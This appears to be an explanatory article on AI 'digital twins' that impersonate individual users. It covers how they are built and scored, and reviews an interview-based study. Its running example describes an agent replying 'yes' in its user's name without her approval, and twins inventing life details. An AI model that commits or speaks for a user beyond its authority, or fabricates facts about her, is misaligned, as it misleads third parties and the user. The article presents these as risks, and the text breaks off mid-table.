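# How faithfully AI agents can impersonate their individual users

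## What it means for an AI agent to impersonate its user

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer, write or act as one particular real person. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A model that has no information about the person is called the base model, and it gives much the same answer whoever the person is. A developer turns it into a twin by adding a persona, which is information about the person, ranging from a few demographic facts to a full interview transcript. *TwinVoice* (2025) notes that the term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means the counterpart of a physical system.

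*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) defines a twin by the task of answering questions that its records do not already settle. It adds that no collection of records captures a whole person, so every twin is "lossy", like a compressed photograph, and only has to come close enough to be useful. How close depends on the use. A market researcher who averages over 500 twins can tolerate mistakes that would embarrass someone whose twin writes to her boss.

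An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can send a message or change a calendar as well as write text. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) separates agents that take actions, such as reserving flights, from agents that simulate how people would respond. An agent that impersonates its user does both. According to Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, a model acting for someone succeeds if that person feels well served, while a model standing in as someone succeeds if its answers match what the person would say or do.

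Suppose a user named Nora has an agent with access to her work chat. If the agent finds her an aisle seat because she likes them, it is acting for her, and nobody at the airline mistakes it for Nora. But if a colleague, Daniel, writes to ask whether she will speak on a panel he is organizing for Thursday evening, and the agent replies as Nora, it has to answer as she would.

### Three tasks that people confuse

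Simulating Nora accurately is different from simulating a group of people like her. Suppose Daniel sent his invitation to 100 employees and 60 of them would accept. A simulation that predicts exactly 60 acceptances gets the total right, but it could still be wrong about 80 of the 100 people if it has all 40 refusers accepting and 40 of the accepters refusing. Those errors matter to Nora, though they may not matter to researchers who only want to know how many people will come.

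The first well-known work in this area, *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), was about populations. They gave the language model GPT-3 short backstories taken from thousands of real survey participants, then checked whether its answers showed the same patterns across groups as the human ones. They wrote that success at this does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that a researcher can combine twins of individual people into any group, but cannot split a simulated group back into individuals.

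Imitating someone's manner is a separate task, which covers greetings, sentence length, typos, favourite emojis and how quickly the person gets to the point. *TwinVoice* criticizes earlier work on twins for often focusing narrowly on this. But Daniel needs the reply to predict correctly what Nora would say or choose, in this case whether she would accept and on what conditions.

An agent can sound like its user without giving the user's answers, or the reverse. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built several simulations of a volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Asked whether big or smaller cities appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. A model trained on the volunteer's messages replied "Ah, that's a tough one", said both had their appeal and returned the question. The reply is a natural chat message,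 but it leaves out the volunteer's opinion. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, the reporter's AI twin did not talk like him at all, but it correctly answered that his family had dogs when he was growing up, which he had never told the interviewer.

An AI twin can converse fluently and still not make the choices its user would. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that twins could carry on a first conversation with a stranger's twin but did not reliably judge the partner the way their owners had.

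### From survey samples to particular people

The phrase "silicon samples", for simulated respondents who stand in for a survey population, comes from *Out of One, Many* (2022). The next year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues published *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 simulated characters lived in a small virtual town, remembered events and made plans. The goal was believable behaviour, and because the characters were fictional, there was no real person to check them against. An early project that did have a real person for comparison was *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), for which researchers trained GPT-3 further on Daniel Dennett's works and asked Dennett himself ten philosophical questions. Digital twins of ordinary people became numerous in 2024, when Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults and simulated each one for *AI Simulations Grounded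 in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University took twins made from people's answers to long questionnaires and tested them on new questions. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes this development as a move from matching populations to modelling individuals. By 2026, researchers were also building twins from private message archives and having them talk with other people.

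### How developers build a twin

The work starts with records, and the kind of record limits what the twin can get right.

An interview records a person's own account of her life. In the Stanford study, Park and colleagues used an AI voice interviewer that followed a fixed list of topics, from childhood and family to present-day social issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The two-hour interviews produced transcripts averaging about 6,500 words. In hers, Nora might say that she hates public speaking, or that she looks after her father in the evenings. She probably would not mention Daniel.

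Surveys record standard answers to standard questions, which makes people easy to compare. Each twin in the Columbia work is built from one person's answers to 500 questions, given over four sessions totalling about 145 minutes. Of these questions, 279 come from personality tests and 85 measure cognitive abilities. The rest cover economic preferences, pricing, demographics and well-known experiments on biases in judgement. Such answers could measure Nora's extraversion quite precisely but still give little evidence of how she turns down a friend.

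Message archives are closest to the task of answering Daniel, and also the messiest. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) ran an impersonation experiment using the lead author's own archive of 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations on six platforms, from 2013 to 2024. He wrote only 38.9% of the messages, and his correspondents wrote the rest. The dating apps exported only his side. Half of the conversations had five messages or fewer. Such an archive shows how someone really writes, and to whom, but people seldom tell their friends why they hold their views, and anything they settle in person is missing.

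The developer then has to get the records into the model, and there are three ways of doing so, which developers often combine.

1. Put the records in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. Park and colleagues inserted the whole interview transcript each time they asked a question. A developer can also insert a summary, though Kinzinger and Hartmann found that, with the fullest records, the raw list of past questions and answers gave more accurate twins than a written portrait in all three models they tried.
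2. Use retrieval, which means searching the records for relevant passages and placing only those in the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues cut the archive into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), used the current chat as the search query and fetched the 50 chunks closest in meaning. Guo and colleagues also tried a memory system, a relative of retrieval that likewise leaves the model itself unchanged.
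3. Use fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Guo and colleagues did this with an archive of 72,652 messages. They trained only a small set of added weights, because retraining the full model had made it substantially worse.

Each method can fail differently. Suppose Nora told her sister in March that she was finished with evening events. If the whole archive fits in the prompt, the prompt at least includes that message. With retrieval, a search based on Daniel's words about a panel may return years of cheerful messages about panels and rank the one to her sister too low to fetch. Fine-tuning on the archive may make the model more likely to write "count me in", as Nora often does, without preserving the one time she changed her mind. Guo and colleagues found a similar division, with fine-tuning helping mainly with everyday style,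 and retrieval and memory with opinions and preferences.

Finally, the developer instructs the model to answer as the person. Wellyanto and colleagues used a prompt of about 31,000 tokens, of which about 25,000 were retrieved messages. An autobiography that the lead author had written in an hour took up 3,300 tokens, and the instructions about 1,500. The rest contained his personality scores, a description of his writing style and the state of the chat. The researchers instructed the model to stay on topic, avoid inventing biographical details and leave out the bullet points typical of AI assistants. After each new message, the system assembled a new prompt and sent it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is old by the standards of late 2026.

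When the records don't cover a question, the model still produces an answer. The Scientific American reporter asked his twin about an embarrassing moment and got an invented story about losing his balance at a college party and falling onto a table of snacks. Park, who was on the call, explained that the system makes its best guess when it lacks the facts.

### A reply that sounds right and is wrong

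In the example of Daniel's panel, Nora's agent answers, "Ooh yes, count me in! Thursday's perfect." Nora does write "ooh" and "count me in", she rarely uses more than two sentences, and her calendar is empty on Thursday, so Daniel has no reason to doubt that she wrote the reply. But Nora would have said no, for the reason she gave her sister, or perhaps she would have asked who else was speaking before she agreed.

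Friends of the lead author noticed something similar when they chatted with his imitation. One said it sounded like him but he would have been more proactive. Another called the other player incompetent, got no reaction, and said the real man "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues suspect that their prompt is as much to blame as the model, because its instruction to stay on topic discourages disagreement. Compliance is a bad default for an agent that answers invitations, whatever the cause.

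The opposite mistake is easier to catch. If the agent had written, "Thank you for your kind invitation; regrettably I no longer attend evening engagements," Daniel would have found it odd, and perhaps asked Nora about it, but he would have had the correct answer. Imitating a user's style well removes the oddness that might have prompted him to check, so improving style alone can make an agent's wrong decisions harder to notice.

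### Four roles, from private guess to commitment

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do with it. In the mildest role, the agent makes a private prediction that nobody else acts on. For example, it predicts that Nora will decline and moves Daniel's message down her inbox, or a researcher records the prediction and compares it with her real answer.

Drafting for approval comes next, and it is already an ordinary product feature. In *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), Google announced email drafts that match the tone and style of the user's earlier emails and draw on files in Google Drive. Users can edit the related suggested replies before they tap "Send", according to a Google help page. Nora can still change the yes to a no if she reads the draft before sending it.

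In the third role, the agent writes to other people without showing Nora the text first. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for passing access rights between services, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent impersonates its principal, the person it acts for, when the recipient cannot tell the two apart. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and openly represents the principal. Daniel would see a message from Nora in the first case and a message from Nora's assistant in the second. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents now often impersonate their users in ways that outside services cannot see, and recommends access credentials that name both the user and the agent.

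The most consequential role is making commitments. The test agent in *Trilemma* (2026) is similar to Nora's. It works for one employee, and its posts in the workplace chat program Slack appear under that employee's name. Under its instructions, it must read the employee's recent direct messages with a colleague before dealing with that colleague, and must not commit the employee to anything "without knowing where they stand". It can also send a notification to the employee's phone. These instructions are sensible, but they don't specify how much evidence counts as knowing. A dozen messages in which Nora says yes to panels might seem like enough.

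Most proposals therefore restrict the agent's authority rather than rely on its judgement. All 12 participants in Fell's study of household energy agents at first preferred one that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom as they came to trust it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with third parties, reports proposals to limit what is delegated and to let participants veto an AI's suggestions. Wellyanto and colleagues would allow full autonomy only for low-stakes tasks. They would require human approval for high-impact ones, such as financial commitments and legally binding decisions, and enforce this with controls outside the prompt. Nora's yes to Daniel shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of task. It costs no money and isn't legally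 binding, so a rule based on those two examples would let the agent send it without her approval, and Daniel would print her name on the programme.

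## How fidelity is measured and why high scores can mislead

Before Nora lets an agent reply to Daniel, she needs to know how often it would answer as she would. Researchers measure this by withholding some of a person's real answers from the agent, asking it the same questions, and comparing its answers with the person's. Different formulas can produce very different scores from the same comparison, so "85 percent accurate" means little unless the formula is given.

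In the invented example below, Nora, Daniel and their colleague Omar have rated their agreement with three statements from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The bottom row gives the item mean, the average human answer to each question. For now, we assume that all three would repeat these answers exactly if asked again.

| | "I keep my promises" | "I enjoy speaking in public" | "I would work on weekends" |
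|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Daniel | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Omar | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Item mean | 8 | 5 | 2 |

### The formulas

The simplest measure is exact-match accuracy:

exact-match accuracy = identical answers ÷ answers compared

Park and colleagues use exact matching to score predictions on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion in which many answers are categories. Exact matching is harsh on an 11-point scale. If Nora answers 2, a prediction of 3 counts as just as wrong as a prediction of 10.

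Many studies therefore give credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

The absolute error is the distance between the predicted and the real answer. If the twin predicts 4 where Nora answers 2, its accuracy on that question is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which describes the dataset behind the Columbia twins, scores its twins this way. On a yes-or-no question, the formula gives the same result as exact match.

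People don't always agree with themselves, so some studies divide by retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again, usually two to four weeks later:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ retest agreement

Suppose a twin matches 68 percent of a person's answers, and the person matches 80 percent of her own when asked again. The normalized score is 68/80, or 85 percent, so a headline could call the twin "85 percent accurate" even though it gets 32 of every 100 answers wrong.

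The remaining measures use correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two lists rise and fall together. With x for the real answers, y for the predictions and a bar for an average, the formula is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A correlation measures different things depending on which lists it compares. A correlation across people for one question uses a column of the table. For public speaking, it compares the real answers 2, 6 and 7 with the three twins' predictions, and it is high if the twins put Nora below Daniel and Omar. A correlation across questions for one person uses a row. For Nora, it compares her answers 8, 2 and 2 with her twin's three predictions, and it is high if the twin predicts higher ratings for the statements she rates highly. Peng and colleagues point out that they calculated their correlations across people, while the Stanford study,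 which reported much higher correlations, calculated them across questions.

### One prediction for everybody

A predictor with no information about Nora, Daniel or Omar could predict the item means, 8, 5 and 2, for each of them. A second could always predict one point below each person's actual answer. A third could mix people up, predicting Daniel's answers for Nora, Omar's for Daniel and Nora's for Omar.

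| Predictor | Exact match | Accuracy (distance) | Average correlation across questions | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item means for everyone | 22% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Right person, one point too low | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Somebody else's answers | 0% | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.50 |

The item means score 0.89 on accuracy because most people answer fairly close to the average, and 0.91 on correlation across questions because the questions differ. Anyone who knows that people tend to value promises and dislike weekend work will get roughly the right pattern for Nora or almost anyone else. But the item means are three points off on the one statement that bears on Daniel's panel. Only the correlation across people reveals this error. That correlation is undefined when the predictions don't vary from person to person, and researchers record it as zero.

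*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that this weakness is common in published work. Of the 52 empirical papers it reviewed that apply such predictions, only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement measure, and none reported how well the item mean would have done.

Of the three predictors, the one that is always one point low is by far the most informative, even though it scores barely better on accuracy and worse on exact match. A few real answers would reveal its error, and adding one point to each prediction would fix it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that human answers can correct an average error but cannot add information about individuals to predictions that lack it.

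The Columbia study, for example, included a question about feeling a lack of control. Giving the model the full persona instead of demographic facts raised the correlation across people on this question from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins' answers reflected much better who felt less in control, but were about as far from the real answers as before.

The mixed-up predictor has a different lesson. Its average for every question is exactly right, and so is its spread. Researchers often check spread by dividing the standard deviation of the twins' answers by that of the human answers, where a ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion, meaning that the twins differ less from one another than the people do. The item-mean predictor has a ratio of 0 and fails badly. The mixed-up predictor has a ratio of 1 and passes, though every answer belongs to somebody else.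 (Its correlation of −0.50 is an accident of having only three people. In a large sample it would be near zero.)

### Splitting an answer into four parts

To see what a twin has to get right, it helps to divide each answer:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of a person's answer to a particular question that neither the item mean nor that general tendency explains. Noise is the part of an answer that changes from one occasion to the next.

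Nora's answers differ from the item means by 0, −3 and 0. These differences average −1, which is her person signal. Subtracting it from each difference leaves her person-by-item signal. The table shows the same calculation for the others.

| | Differences from the item means | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0, −3, 0 | −1 | +1, −2, +1 |
| Daniel | +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 0, 0, 0 |
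| Omar | −1, +2, −1 | 0 | −1, +2, −1 |

Daniel rates everything a point higher than average. Omar has no general tendency to rate things high or low, but he likes public speaking more than most people and weekend work less. Nora's answer of 2 on public speaking is 5 − 1 − 2.

The example so far has left out noise. Suppose Nora fills in the survey after a bad presentation and answers 1 instead of her usual 2. Her answer is now 5 − 1 − 2 − 1, where the last −1 is noise. A researcher who sees only the 1 can't tell which part of it would recur. To separate noise from signal, researchers need repeated answers from the same people to the same questions.

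The split also shows how much a twin can miss even when it captures a person's general tendencies. In this example, the squared differences from the item means add up to 18, of which the person signal accounts for 6 and the person-by-item signal for 12. A twin that had learned only general tendencies would predict 4 for Nora on public speaking, which is in the right direction but two points too high. It would predict 5 for Omar, who answers 7. The ratio between the two signals is 2 to 1 here, but Ahn and colleagues put it at roughly 8.5 to 1 in one real survey panel.

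They score predictions with a measure they call de-meaned R², which item means can't inflate. It subtracts the human item mean from both the real answers and the predictions, correlates the remainders across all people and questions, and squares the result. The twin that captures only general tendencies scores 6/18, or one third. The predictor that is always one point too low scores a perfect 1, so de-meaned R² still needs to be paired with a measure of error.

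A persona can supply the person signal through fairly general facts, but the person-by-item signal requires something in the persona that relates to the question. A personality test that places Nora slightly below average on sociability won't show that she dreads microphones, but one sentence in an interview might.

### What a score has to beat

An accuracy figure means little without baselines to compare it with. On the 0-to-10 scale above, random answers would score about 0.65, and answering 5 every time would score 0.73. A study needs several baselines because beating each one rules out a different explanation for a twin's success.

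In another invented case, a researcher asks 100 people whether they would speak at an evening event, and 70 say they would decline. Twins with full personas predict 76 of the 100 answers correctly. The other predictions score as follows.

| Baseline | Correct out of 100 | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | Luck |
| Base model without a persona | 30 | What the model answers when it knows nothing about the person |
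| Majority answer | 70 | What most people say |
| Demographics only | 71 | What people of the same age, sex, education and so on tend to say |
| Another person's persona | 66 | The effect of giving the model any detailed persona |

The base model does so badly in this example because it accepts every invitation. A developer could truthfully advertise that personas raised accuracy by 46 points, but most of that gain comes from the model learning that people often decline, which it could also learn from a stranger's persona. The more relevant numbers for Nora are the twins' leads of six points over the majority baseline and five points over demographics.

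Kinzinger and Hartmann argue that every study of twins should include the base model without a persona, because otherwise readers can't tell what the personal information contributed. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, included it, asking the model each question 500 times to match their 500 respondents, and also tested a persona with only background facts. Even this baseline takes some care. Peng and colleagues found a small positive correlation across people for a model with no persona, which should be impossible if everyone gets the same prompt. The correlation arose because some participants had seen different versions of a question, so the model was responding to the wording.

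The majority baseline requires knowing what most people say. Ahn and colleagues use the mean answer to each item because their answers are numerical, and they calculate it from other participants so that nobody's own answer helps to predict itself. Park and colleagues also tried the most common answers from an earlier public survey. A developer could have looked these up without running the study, so a twin that predicts no better than those answers has not been shown to reflect its individual user.

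The test with another person's persona is the most direct check on individual fidelity. If the score hardly falls when personas are swapped, the twins are interchangeable. The test also takes little compute if everyone answered the same questions, because a researcher can reassign the existing predictions to other participants and recalculate the score without running the model again. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times.

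### People can be more predictable than they are consistent

Dividing by retest agreement has at least two problems, although it seems fair not to expect a twin to match Nora's answers more closely than she does herself when asked again.

At the bottom, it leaves in all the credit for guessing. In the data of Toubia and colleagues, random guessing scores 59 percent and retest agreement is 82 percent, so a random guesser would have a normalized accuracy of 72 percent. One remedy is to calculate how much of the distance between a baseline and retest agreement the twin has covered:

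share of gap closed = (twin − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline)

Suppose that guessing the majority answer is right 60 percent of the time, a twin is right 70 percent of the time, and people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time when retested. The twin's normalized accuracy, its accuracy divided by the retest agreement, is 87.5 percent, but it has closed only half of the gap between the baseline and the retest agreement. Park and colleagues report some of their results as the share of this gap closed, with the demographic simulation as the baseline.

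At the top, retest agreement isn't a true ceiling. Suppose that Nora, asked whether she would like to eat out, says yes 80 percent of the time and no 20 percent of the time, depending on her mood. The chance that two of her answers agree is the chance of two yeses plus the chance of two noes:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Suppose Nora answers yes to a question 80 percent of the time, independently each time she is asked. Her answers on two occasions then match 68 percent of the time. A twin that always predicts yes is right 80 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by her self-consistency, is 118 percent. It scores above 100 percent because it never predicts no, whereas Nora's earlier answer was sometimes no, so the score is not evidence that it understands her better than she does. Always predicting the more likely answer has the same effect on any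 two-option question, unless the person chooses both options equally often or always chooses the same one.

Noise in people's answers also limits correlations. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats an observed score as a stable true score plus noise. Reliability is the stable share of the variation between people, estimated by the correlation between two rounds of answers. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people judge images, sets its ceiling using the textbook result that an observed score correlates with the true score at the square root of the reliability. If people's two rounds of answers correlate at 0.64, a twin that predicted their true scores exactly could reach a correlation of 0.80 with their answers. People's own earlier answers reach only 0.64 because they also contain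 noise.

Some studies adjust for this with Spearman's correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the people's and the twins' reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.40, human reliability is 0.64 and the twins are perfectly consistent (a reliability of 1), the corrected figure is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.50. This estimates how closely the twins follow people's stable views, not the accuracy Nora can expect from her agent on a particular day.

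Retest agreement can also fall because people change. If Nora gives up public speaking between the two sessions, her two sets of answers agree less, but her twin's raw score stays the same because researchers usually compare the twin with her first answers. The normalized score then rises even though the twin is no more accurate.

For people who waver, it makes more sense to ask the twin for a probability. The Brier score, which Park and colleagues calculated for 200 participants, measures how good such probabilities are. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the predicted probability of yes and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower scores are better. On Nora's restaurant question, a prediction of 80 percent averages 0.16, 100 percent averages 0.20, and 50 percent averages 0.25. A well-judged 80 percent would also be more useful to an agent than a bare yes,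 because the agent could use it to decide whether to check with Nora first.

### Fluency, personality scores and approval from strangers

A score can be free of these arithmetical problems and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) applies two parts of this idea to twins: construct representation, which concerns how an answer comes about, and nomothetic span, which concerns how scores relate to other scores.

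One test checked whether the twins reproduce anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to drift towards a number they have just seen. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, twins built on three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, in 93 to nearly 100 percent of cases. They were recalling a fact, but the question was meant to show how a particular person guesses.

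Nomothetic span concerns whether twins' answers follow the same patterns as people's. If people who dislike public speaking also tend to avoid parties, twins' answers should show that link at about the same strength. Zhang and Ma found that one model sorted personality questions into the expected five groups even when its prompt contained only the task, presumably because it had learned the textbook structure of personality in training. But in their main personality study, no set of twins passed the stricter check of whether individual questions carry the same weight for twins as for people.

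Personality scores are standard and easy to compare, but they average over many questions, which removes much of the person-by-item signal. Someone who answered 7, 4 and 1 to the three statements would have the same average as Nora, but might well accept Daniel's invitation. In the Stanford study, simulations given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits. Yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everybody. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so predicting the average for each trait can produce a high correlation across traits, just as the item means did well on Nora's row.

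Fluent writing is also misleading. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of whether a reply fits a given character, a common way to evaluate role-playing systems. In the easy test, the mismatches paired a reply with the opposite of the trait it expressed. In the hard test, the mismatches were subtler, such as a sensible reply to the same situation written for a different trait. On the strictest measure, GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, fell from 97 percent on the easy test to 45 percent on the hard one. A smaller model did considerably better when it judged the reply's goal, attitude to the other person and style separately. But the characters were types, such as "highly agreeable", and a judge that can recognize an agreeable reply may still be unable to tell whether a particular user would have written it.

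Human judges who don't know Nora have the same handicap, since they can't know that she has given up evening events. Guo and colleagues therefore gave their Individual Turing Test to both strangers and people who knew the volunteer. Daniel's case shows that acquaintances can misjudge an imitation too.

A better test for Nora's agent would use invitations she has already answered. The developer would remove her replies from the records, along with any later messages that reveal them, and have the agent decide how to answer each invitation. He would then compare its decisions with hers, and with those of an agent built from Omar's messages.

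## What interviews reveal about a person's later answers

Few people have hundreds of thousands of messages to give a model, so the obvious way to tell it about Nora is to interview her. Park and colleagues' Stanford study of 1,052 American adults is still the most detailed test of how well that works. In the summer of 2024, each participant completed a two-hour interview, then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality test, played five short games for money and took part in five psychology experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

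The researchers gave the model five kinds of persona for each person:

- demographic facts (age, gender, race, political ideology and party)
- a paragraph in which the participant described themselves as they might to a stranger
- the participant's answers to other survey questions
- the interview transcript
- the transcript and the survey answers together

The researchers withheld from each twin the survey answer it had to predict, and for personality they also withheld every question about the trait they were testing. Preventing leaks was harder with the interview transcripts, because some interview and survey questions overlapped. The researchers compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question, leaving 150. One of the dropped questions was whether the participant's mother had worked for pay while they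 were growing up. With the 27 questions included, the interview twins score about three points higher.

### The 85 percent claim and its revision

The first version of the study, from November 2024, became known for finding that twins given the interview transcripts and run on OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. The November 2026 revision uses a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, keeps only the screened questions, and leads with raw accuracy.

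| Predictor | Survey accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance from majority to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin, self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Twin, demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin, survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
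| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The best twin that needed no extra training gets 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92 percent of retest agreement, which sounds close to a copy of the person. But the majority baseline already gets 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or 75 percent. The last column takes that head start away:

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2 = 67%

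Two thirds of the distance is a substantial result and good evidence of individual fidelity on survey questions. In a re-run of tests from the Columbia work, these twins also matched their own person's answers more often than they matched the answers of a model with no persona. The older result looks weaker by the same measure, since the GPT-4o interview twins were right 65.6 percent of the time on the 150 screened questions, which covers only 31 percent of the distance.

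Demographic facts barely improve a model's predictions. A model given Nora's age, gender, race and politics predicts her answers about one point better than a list of the most common answers would, and giving it a paragraph she wrote about herself instead works no better. All the twins were least accurate for people who had not finished high school and for those with household incomes under $10,000, though these participants' own answers also changed the most over two weeks.

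Park and colleagues also tried decision trees, a conventional machine-learning method, and trained them on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. With survey answers and demographics as input, the trees reached 72.6 percent, the same as the best prompted twin within the margin of error. Trained on only 200 other people's answers per question, they still reached 69.8 percent, about the same as the interview twins. A pollster who can afford a few hundred real respondents may therefore not need twins. Nora's agent can't use this method, because nobody has 200 other people's replies to Daniel.

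The fine-tuned model in the table is Qwen3.5-27B, which has publicly available weights. The researchers trained it on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. The same model scored 69.0 percent before this training, and a version trained on and given only demographics scored 62.2 percent. So training helps, but mostly when the model also has information about the individual beyond demographics. Its drawback, like that of the trees, is that training requires real answers to the target questions.

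All these scores compare the twins' answers with the ones people gave in the first round, but an agent has to predict what its user would say later. Against the second round, the scores fall from 72.8 to 70.7 percent for the combined twins, from 69.3 to 67.7 percent for the survey twins and from 69.4 to 68.5 percent for the interview twins. The survey twins probably lose more than the interview twins partly because people gave the survey answers in the same sitting as the first-round answers being predicted, so both reflect the same mood or passing opinion.

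Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They had collected the data and run the first analyses before founding the company, but the revision came afterwards. The code and aggregate results are public.

### How much of it is lookup

A transcript can help the model by stating the answer to a question or by giving information that implies it. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check each transcript against each of the 150 questions. It found the answer stated for 10.5 percent of the questions and implied for another 31 percent. One participant said, "I usually vote in every election. Very rare do I miss," so the model can infer that this person voted in 2016. Another had been on disability for about 17 years and so presumably had no supervisor at work.

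The transcripts stated or implied the answer to 70 percent of questions about facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of questions on political, social and moral attitudes. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, object that the interview and the survey cover many of the same parts of life, so some of the gain may come from answers that leaked into the persona. The screening removed repeated questions but could not remove overlapping subjects. Finding answers in the transcript can't explain the whole gain, though, because the interview twins still beat the demographic ones by five points where the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer.

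When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The remaining fifth kept about three quarters of the gain over demographics. Bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking, scored 68.7 percent. How Nora talks therefore adds little to predictions of her survey answers, though it would matter a great deal for an agent that writes in her name.

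### Personality improves, paid choices do not

Across each person's five personality traits, the interview twins' scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the person's own, compared with 0.86 for the combined twins and 0.95 for the participants' own retest. Across people, the correlation was only 0.56 for the interview twins and 0.86 for the retest. The interview twins' average error was 0.57 points on the five-point scale, which is better than the 0.65 from predicting the average for everyone but nearly twice the participants' retest error of 0.30. The interview twins also tended to make people's high and low traits slightly more extreme than they were.

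The agents did worse on the paid games. In the dictator game, a participant divides $5 between themselves and a stranger. In the trust game, the first player can send up to $3 to a second player, the researchers triple the amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. Each role counts as a separate test. The other two games test whether people contribute to a shared pot and whether they cooperate with a partner they could exploit. The researchers told participants that one of the five choices would determine a real bonus.

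With all choices scaled from 0 to 1, the demographic twins were off by 0.27 on average, the interview twins by 0.28 and the combined twins by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was room to do better. The twins were also poor at telling generous people from selfish ones. Within each game, the interview twins' choices correlated with people's at only 0.11 on average, while people's own choices in the two rounds correlated at 0.44.

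In the check described above, Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis in the transcripts for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5 percent of cases. The model therefore seems to default to its own behavior. With no persona, it sends half the money in the trust game, and every kind of twin sent close to that, between 51 and 59 percent. The real participants sent 68 percent.

The partner game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, shows that twins can match the group average more closely without predicting individuals any better. The demographic twins cooperated 98 percent of the time, the combined twins 70 percent and the people 64 percent. But the correlation between a combined twin's choice and its own person's choice was 0.04, so the combined twins barely predicted which people would cooperate.

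### Eight ways in which a crowd of twins differs from the people

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had found in simulated samples.

| Distortion | Demographic twins | Combined twins | People | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers too high or low (in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
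| Distance between the two sets of answers (in answer options) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
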